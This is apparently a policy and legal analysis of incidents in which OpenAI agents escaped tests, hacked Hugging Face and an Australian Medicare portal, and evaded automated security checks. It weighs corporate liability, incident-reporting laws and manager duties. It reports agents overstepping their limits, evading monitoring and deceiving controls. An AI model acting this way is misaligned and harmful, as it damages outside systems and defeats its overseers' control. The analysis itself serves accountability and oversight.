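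Those decisions can change the public record a great deal. Fortune counted 19 published cases by October 16, whereas OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control. If the two figures cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of them, but the figures may not be comparable. An agent that breaks out of a test but reaches nobody else's systems might count as a loss of control without meeting the framework's standard for publication. OpenAI may also have delayed publishing some cases so that it could notify affected organizations first, which would be a good reason to wait.

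OpenAI's plans for handling incidents internally leave it with similar discretion. In August the company said it was developing severity levels that would determine when staff must escalate a problem and who must respond. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the changes, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. These arrangements give named people some responsibility, but neither group is independent of OpenAI. An outside evaluator could check the company's classifications by drawing its own random sample of runs, including ones OpenAI had found harmless, and counting how many the evaluator would have reported.

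### The other state and federal inquiries

Other states had begun asking questions within two weeks of the disclosure. In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition wrote in its letter that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was secure and isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general also told the company to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. That demand could matter because the best evidence about June 27 may be in chat messages and alert logs, which companies often delete on a schedule.

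The letter also criticized OpenAI for running the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. On its own this is a weak criticism, because a developer has to turn the filters off to learn how dangerous a model would be without them, and that is useful to know before release. But turning off one safeguard increases the need to check the others, and by late May OpenAI had evidence that its main remaining safeguard, the internet restriction, had failed.

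At least eight states were already suing OpenAI. Boone reports that they allege ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous advice. Those suits concern a product on sale to the public, so they would add little to a claim that OpenAI regularly lost control of agents in testing. At most, they could support a broader argument that the company released or tested products before it was ready to manage the risks.

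The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Testimony under oath could fill some gaps in OpenAI's account, such as who approved the July 7 restart. The Commission is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it faces some of the same doubts about internal tests as California does.

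### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

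The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that does not show the dismissals were connected to it. The dismissals matter here mainly because OpenAI's failure in June and July was partly a failure to communicate. Its new escalation rules depend on employees being willing to report a problem before they are sure of it, or to stop an expensive test, without fear of retaliation.

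OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information. Details of how agents escaped could help someone attack other companies, and an evaluator's access to some confidential material does not entitle every employee to send it more. The substitution test can help in choosing between the two accounts. OpenAI's explanation becomes hard to believe if other researchers shared similar material with METR in the same way and kept their jobs. It becomes much more credible if the company had a clear rule, had told the three about it, and had disciplined people who broke it for reasons unrelated to safety.

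## The Medicare portal breach and corporate fault in Australian law

About three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another of the company's agents got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had told it to break in, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not notice until August. A person who did this deliberately would probably have committed a crime. Australia's federal criminal code has unusually detailed rules for finding a company at fault when no employee meant to commit an offence, so the breach is a good test of how much such rules cover.

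### Ninety-two days from the breach to the prime minister

On November 23, 2026, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them for its timeline. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures.

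The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read some of the site's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or login details.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
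| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email and start to assess it | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
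| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know by now | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), probably because it was still June 18 in California.

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. During the first 54, its staff seem not to have known about the breach. They found it in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, so any monitoring OpenAI had in June either raised no alert or raised one that nobody acted on. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the flaw in the portal was still open and anyone else who found it could have used it. A company needs time to confirm an intrusion and work out whom to tell, and OpenAI had dozens of other organizations to notify, but it could have sent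 a two-line warning in August before finishing its investigation.

OpenAI also sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). On September 29 the company apologized and said it should have handled its response better, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

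Services Australia had its own failures. It had left a public website open to this kind of attack. Its security team checked the inbox in a "daily sweep", but nobody noticed the email on the day it arrived. A Thursday sweep at the same hour as Friday's would have caught it. Staff did not start validating the flaw until Monday, although the agency has a round-the-clock security centre. The person who opened the email on Friday afternoon easily passes the substitution test, since any colleague following the same routine would have found it at the same time. The fault lies in the routine, which had no faster route for a developer's report of its own intrusion than for an ordinary tip.

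The agency's nine days made little difference because this breach was long over. They would matter much more if an agent were still inside a system copying medical records.

### An offence that requires intention

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie named unauthorized access to restricted data as a relevant federal offence, but could not say whether anyone had committed it. Under section 478.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally caused the access and knew it was unauthorized.

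Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person and cannot form an intention in law, so the prosecutor has to prove the intention and knowledge of the person or company behind it. Hattie thinks this will be very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The law firm Sparke Helmore reaches a similar view in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* and adds that collecting evidence across borders would be hard.

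Causation is less of an obstacle, because under the Code a person causes unauthorized access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's employees built the agent and set it to work. There could be more argument over whether the data was "restricted", meaning protected by an access control system. OpenAI might say that a server that supplied data without requiring a password had no such protection. That argument is weaker for the internal program files than for the statistics, because the site did not offer those files to the public.

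### How the Criminal Code finds fault in a company

A company cannot intend anything in the ordinary sense either, so the Code has rules for attributing a state of mind to it. They are in Part 2.5. The physical acts of an employee, agent or officer count as the company's if that person was acting within the scope of his or her job or authority. ("Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone authorized to act for another.) For an offence of intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must also show that the company expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. Section 12.3 lists four ways to do so:

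- The board carried out the conduct, or authorized or permitted it.
- A "high managerial agent" did so, meaning someone whose duties are so responsible that his or her conduct can fairly represent the company's policy. The company escapes on this ground if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct.
- The company had a corporate culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the provision.
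- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to comply with it.

Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice that exists across the company or in the part of it where the events took place. A written ban on hacking would therefore not protect a company whose research team ignored it every day.

Under a separate rule for negligence, a company can be negligent even if no individual was, as long as its conduct is negligent "when viewed as a whole". A court judges this by adding together what any number of the company's people did. Evidence can include inadequate management or supervision, or a failure to provide adequate systems for passing information to the people who needed it. Criminal negligence requires such a great departure from reasonable care, and such a high risk, that the conduct deserves punishment.

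The negligence rule fits the breach best. OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards work on other people's websites, and nobody noticed for 54 days that it had broken into one. Whether that was bad enough to be criminal would depend on how likely such an intrusion seemed in June. But section 478.1 requires intention and knowledge, so negligence alone cannot make OpenAI guilty under it.

Trying to establish corporate fault through the board or senior managers is also unlikely to succeed. No public evidence suggests that any of them knew of the breach before August, and recklessness on their part would not be enough for an offence that requires intention.

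The remaining basis for fault is corporate culture. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's research teams treated intrusions as an acceptable consequence of testing. By late May one internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and the testing continued. OpenAI could answer that its staff tolerated a risk, not hacking, and that the company searched its own records and reported what it found. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if messages showed that staff saw agents attacking outsiders' websites before June 19 and let them continue.

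It is also unsettled whether a prosecutor can rely on a company's culture if no human intended the access. Section 12.3 concerns a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", which seems to assume that somebody committed one, so a judge might decide that there was no offence for the culture to permit. A judge could instead conclude that Parliament wrote the culture provisions for cases in which no individual's guilt can explain what the company did. Courts have seldom interpreted the provisions, and never for an AI agent's actions.

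### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has developed a different way of finding a company's state of mind, which she calls systems intentionality. On this theory, a company reveals what it intends and knows through its systems of conduct, meaning the policies and practices it regularly uses to get things done. Suppose a bank's software records that a customer has died and goes on charging the account for financial advice. Even if no employee decided to charge dead customers, the bank set up a process that uses the information about the death and still takes the money. If the bank keeps running that process, a court can infer that it intends to collect those fees.

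The High Court of Australia considered the idea in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online courses to students who paid with government loans. Outside recruiters signed up many of the students. The college had two safeguards against recruiters who misled people. Its staff telephoned new students to check that they wanted the course, and it withdrew students who showed no sign of studying before they incurred the debt. In September 2015 it dropped both safeguards to raise enrolments. More people then ended up with debts for courses they never started, and the government paid the college for those courses.

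The consumer regulator sued for unconscionable conduct, and the High Court unanimously dismissed the college's appeal. Because the college knew what the safeguards were for when it removed them, its decision to run the system and keep running it was enough evidence of fault. A court did not have to find one manager who wanted to trap students.

The Court held an individual, Blake Wills, liable as well as the college, because he was knowingly concerned in its conduct. Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and later the college's acting chief executive. The regulator had to prove that he knew the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, but not that he thought it was unconscionable.

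In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant says the High Court approved her model. Some of the justices drew on it, but the case was civil, and the ban on unconscionable conduct does not strictly require proof of intention. The case therefore gives only indirect support for using the model to prove the intention that section 478.1 requires. A prosecutor could try to introduce the model through the Code's definition of corporate culture, which already covers a "course of conduct or practice".

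In OpenAI's case, the system consisted of giving agents difficult tasks and access to websites, leaving out the safeguards the company used for customers, and looking for misbehaviour mostly afterwards. This suggests that OpenAI accepted the risk of discovering intrusions late, but not that it wanted Medicare's program files. The files were of no obvious use to it, whereas the college earned money from every extra enrolment. The inference would be stronger if OpenAI had known by June that agents with this kind of task regularly broke into websites and had kept assigning such tasks unchanged.

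In her article, Bant also applies the theory to Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government used automated income averaging to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients. She concludes that the scheme points to a culpable organizational mindset, beyond the individual mistakes and ignorance that ministers and senior officials claimed. The department that ran Robodebt is now called Services Australia, and its handling of OpenAI's email was far less serious. Staff check the public inbox once a day, which suggests that the agency was careless in not expecting urgent news there, but not hostile to anyone.

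### Adding up what employees know

American courts have a related doctrine called collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts.

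The doctrine prevents a company from escaping liability by dividing information among its staff. It combines employees' knowledge but not their intentions, so in the bank's case the prosecution also had to prove that the bank had acted wilfully. Prosecutors relied on evidence of flagrant indifference to the reporting rule. Other courts, including Australian ones, have been wary of the doctrine. In a 2010 civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the use of collective knowledge to prove a guilty state of mind. In *Commonwealth Bank v Kojic* (2016), an Australian appeals court would not combine what two bank officers separately knew to find that the bank had acted unconscionably. Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code expressly provides for combining employees' conduct only for negligence.

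Even the American version of the doctrine would probably not cover the Medicare breach. On June 19, different people at OpenAI may have known that the agent lacked safeguards, that it could use websites and that other agents had evaded restrictions. Combined, this would be knowledge of a risk. OpenAI's logs recorded that the agent was inside the portal, but apparently no employee knew it, and the doctrine combines only what people know. The security team knew by August 12, but learning of an intrusion afterwards does not make it intentional.

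US hacking law has a similar gap. After the Hugging Face attack, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argued that a company which disables safeguards and leaves an AI model connected to outside networks could be liable under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that has a recklessness standard. But that standard applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, which is the same difficulty as in Australia.

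### Patterns and design as evidence

The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule of attribution. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes his proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it. Courts would then infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

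Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, calls this an elegant repair but objects that a pattern may be hard to prove. He adds that under a pure rule of attribution, as under vicarious liability, the quality of a company's safeguards does not affect the result. The Medicare breach alone could not establish a pattern, but the notices to dozens of other organizations might, if they showed that agents had repeatedly broken into websites in the same way and that OpenAI had known.

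A prosecutor could also treat the design of an AI system as evidence of what its developer was willing to accept. The evidence would include the behaviour the developer rewarded in training, the limits it left out, and what it had seen the system do in earlier tests. Dana McKay, a technology academic at RMIT University, made a similar argument, telling Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned because developers program the models to overcome obstacles. The models in the Hugging Face attack had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, but OpenAI has not said whether the Medicare agent had the same training.

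An agent's design is good evidence of what its developer should have expected but weaker evidence of what the developer intended. An agent that keeps trying after a failed search is useful to a researcher, but the same persistence may make it dangerous to a badly protected website. Employers who pay sales bonuses know that some staff will cheat to earn them, and nobody concludes that the employers intend the cheating. Inferring intention becomes reasonable when a developer has seen a particular reward lead to break-ins and keeps it anyway. That developer would be in much the same position as Captain Cook College after September 2015.

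### Whether to prosecute OpenAI

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thinks Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should also answer for the breach. He told Information Age that OpenAI's security was woeful and that it could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have been sensible for a hacking test, but this agent's task was to research medical spending, which is hard to do offline. Limiting the agent to a list of approved websites, or blocking anything except ordinary page requests, would have been a more realistic precaution. McKay argued for acting because she thought it would set a poor precedent if nobody challenged the first known case of an AI agent attacking a foreign government by itself.

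The case against individual officers is weaker than the case against the company. Wills was liable because he knew the essential facts while the college was still acting on them. To convict an OpenAI executive over the access itself, a prosecutor would need evidence of the executive's knowledge and intention before or during the early hours of June 19, and nobody has published any. An executive who learned of the breach in August and approved a month's delay might deserve blame for the delay, but not for the unauthorized access.

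A conviction would matter mainly as public condemnation, because the fine would be negligible for OpenAI. The maximum sentence under section 478.1 is two years in prison, which federal sentencing rules convert to a maximum fine of roughly 200,000 Australian dollars for a company. A failed prosecution might leave the impression that OpenAI had done nothing wrong.

In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November OpenAI was not going to face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped because it had not technically broken the law, but he did not answer directly.

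### Australia's planned legislation

On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, but it has not released the findings. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed the country's cyber security agencies to be among the best in the world, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders cannot compare his claim with what the report found about the unread email.

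One recommendation is that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A prosecutor would no longer need to find intention in the agent, an employee or the corporate culture. The trial would instead be about OpenAI's precautions, such as its monitoring and its limits on what agents could do online. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

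Slabe proposed a similar offence in August, based on a British law that makes large organizations liable for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. The Australian recommendation does not specify who would have to prove what.

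Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, so the harm might not reach the threshold in Slabe's version. He again gave no direct answer when asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed Australian laws. An offence limited to serious harm would leave most near misses to regulators, even when the harm was limited only because of which website the agent happened to try.

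The planned regulator could act before any harm occurs. Under legislation the government intends to introduce in 2027, companies developing the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents to the government rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not comply, and the review suggested criminal penalties for egregious cases.

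The benefit of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked. It could even discourage a company from searching old logs, the incentive problem that Arlen and Kraakman described. The review partly addresses this by also recommending that legal protections be explored for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

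The government will also need people to receive faster notices. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. If a developer had reported within three days to the same public inbox, the news could still have taken another nine days to reach the officials who coordinate the national response.

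## New duties on AI developers and on their managers

Australia's planned legislation would join several laws that place duties directly on AI developers. Such a duty can concern the company's process, a harmful event or a named person, and the choice affects what an investigator looks for. After the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, an investigator applying a process duty would ask whether OpenAI had a procedure for alerts like the one its on-call staff received in June, and followed it. If the duty concerned events, the investigator would ask how much harm the break-in did and how soon OpenAI reported it. If it fell on a person, the investigator would ask which manager was responsible for hacking tests and what that manager had done to keep them under control. The newest AI laws rely almost entirely on duties about process and events.

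### Following a plan the company wrote itself

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer it. The table compares both laws with the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

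| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Providers of general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
| What the company must write and follow | A published safety framework | A published framework that describes its methods "in detail" | Risk assessment, testing and security measures; companies that sign the EU code of practice also write a framework |
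| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

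Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, responds to incidents and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer chooses its own tests and precautions, but it breaks the law if it does not follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that rules made too early could entrench bad policies.

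A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied with SB 53. Under the US sentencing guidelines, by contrast, a judge can find a company's compliance program inadequate. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a developer broke a vague promise.

Whether California could treat the July failure as a breach of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends partly on the framework's wording. The framework states that models run in a closed environment "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. OpenAI's agents reached the internet anyway, but a default restriction does not guarantee that no agent will get past it. The framework also covers internal models only "in some cases", so California would first have to show that it covered the research prototype behind most of the attack.

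It is relatively easy to prove that a developer has not published a document. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million before passing it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Ten late incident reports could cost a developer up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. In the EU, a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal bill, but it had not passed by mid-November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public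 Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

### Which failures a developer must report

SB 53's reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
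- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Deception is the closest fit under the law, since METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. But SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and officials would also have had to show that the catastrophic risk had increased.

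By September 30, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about its models' behaviour (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this behaviour to the state. The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint in November cited older state laws, not SB 53. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

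New York uses the same four categories but is stricter about when the deadline starts. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its determination. A court might still have to decide whether the company "learns" something when only its on-call staff know it.

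The EU code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that neither category clearly covers the incident in which OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The harm was slight, but such an incident gives a developer notice that its agents are acting outside their instructions. If developers report only serious harm, regulators will have trouble knowing whether a failure is a developer's first or one of many.

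### Models that never go on sale

The EU's duties on developers begin only when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. OpenAI says it never placed the research prototype on the market. The AI Act's preamble also leaves out models used purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. These duties could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, because customers could already use it.

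As written, the American laws cover internal models better. They define a developer by the models it trains, whether or not it releases them. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and they can't be more reliable than the assessments they summarize.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, released on or after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer fails to produce court-ordered evidence, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.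 This would help someone like the insurance customer, who could not see how the insurer's software worked.

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A purely internal prototype could therefore fall outside both sets of EU rules.

### A named manager for each area

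None of these laws makes a particular manager answerable for a failure. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, but the contacts' job is to receive inquiries from officials. OpenAI's framework makes two companies responsible for compliance: OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code. It also gives the Irish company's board oversight of the risks in the EU.

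Britain's rules for banks place much more responsibility on individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators approve the people who hold senior posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, so regulators know in advance whom to ask about a failure.

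To penalize a manager, regulators must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. This test resembles negligence, applied to one person's supervision of others. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

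Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system malfunctioned, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 and Abarca £81,620 in 2023. They found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the bank's main supplier was ready. His position was closer to that of a laboratory executive who accepts a team's word that a test environment is sealed than to that of an operator at the keyboard, so he was not a moral crumple zone.

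Reviews of the regime have been favourable, but the evidence is weak. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority found that banks had made a serious effort to apply it but often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Banks have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and neither review measured whether the regime had reduced misconduct. Regulators have fined few senior managers under it. In July 2025 the government proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms.

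### What directors and officers owe in Delaware

The closest American equivalent comes from company law in Delaware, where OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are incorporated. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. The claimant must show either that the directors made no attempt to set up a system of reporting and controls, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either counts as bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed.

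*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received test results showing listeria, but according to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the directors proceed, partly because food safety was critical to an ice cream company. The directors of an AI laboratory might face a similar claim if they had no system for learning whether agents were escaping from tests.

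In 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, held that officers owe this duty too, usually within their own area. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The ruling established that officers could face such a claim, but Laster later dismissed the lawsuit because the company's board had the right to decide whether to sue Fairhurst.

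SB 53 may make these claims easier to prove. It requires large developers to give employees who manage the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Directors who had read three reports about the same fault in a test environment and done nothing could hardly say they had no notice. But quarterly sharing is too slow for an emergency, since a report filed on June 27 could have waited until the end of September.

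### Whether AI laboratories should have responsible managers

OpenAI explained July by saying that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board. That explanation is the best argument for a British-style duty. Their ignorance would probably protect them under *Caremark*, because they could not have consciously ignored something they did not know about. A regulator applying the British test would ask what they had done to make sure such news reached them. A manager who had to answer that question would have had a strong reason to write clear escalation rules before the test began.

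Critics of personal liability worry that a company could give the responsibility to a head of safety who has no power over budgets or release dates, then blame that person when something went wrong. Britain reduces this risk by making the chief executive a senior manager too. A law for AI laboratories would also need to give the named person the power to stop a test or a release without asking permission.

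Managers who fear a penalty may also protect themselves by collecting signatures and memos that would look good in an investigation, canceling useful tests, or avoiding searches of old logs for incidents. The standard of reasonable steps helps only if regulators count a failure to search as unreasonable. That standard is also harder to apply to AI than to banking. A bank executive can compare the bank's controls with those of many similar banks, but only a handful of companies have run large tests of hacking agents, so their managers have little settled practice to use as a comparison.

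Laboratories could also lose staff, since experienced safety researchers are scarce and can find work where no such duty applies. Fines the size of Abarca's are unlikely to drive many of them away, but may also be too small to change much behaviour. A 5 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine costs a manager $5,000 on average, and a bonus for releasing a model on time could be worth far more. A ban from senior posts would be a stronger deterrent but would also discourage more good candidates.

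These objections are good reasons to keep the duty narrow. It could apply only to the few executives who control testing, security and release, and leave out researchers and on-call staff. Regulators could begin with guidance and penalize only obvious failures, such as having no procedure for stopping a dangerous test.

### How an outsider can examine a process

A regulator can't judge whether a manager took reasonable steps, or whether a company followed its framework, from documents the company wrote about itself. SB 53 provides for written reports but not inspectors. An early version of New York's bill would have required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Duball reports that developers have accepted independent auditing in a non-binding agreement with the White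 House. The European Commission has more power because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

Bank examiners in the United States go further still, because they can inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath. By July 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026). In November the OCC issued a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the federal government's new term for AI, which comes from an executive order.

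Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the six things examiners consider under the framework: what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, what controls it has, who is accountable for it, how the bank would contain a failure, and what evidence shows that the controls still work. A bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who monitors the system, and says the monitor should have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". OpenAI's on-call staff may have lacked this in June.

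The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks usually follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. The framework applies to banks that deploy AI models, not to the laboratories that build them, though examiners could ask most of the same questions at a laboratory.

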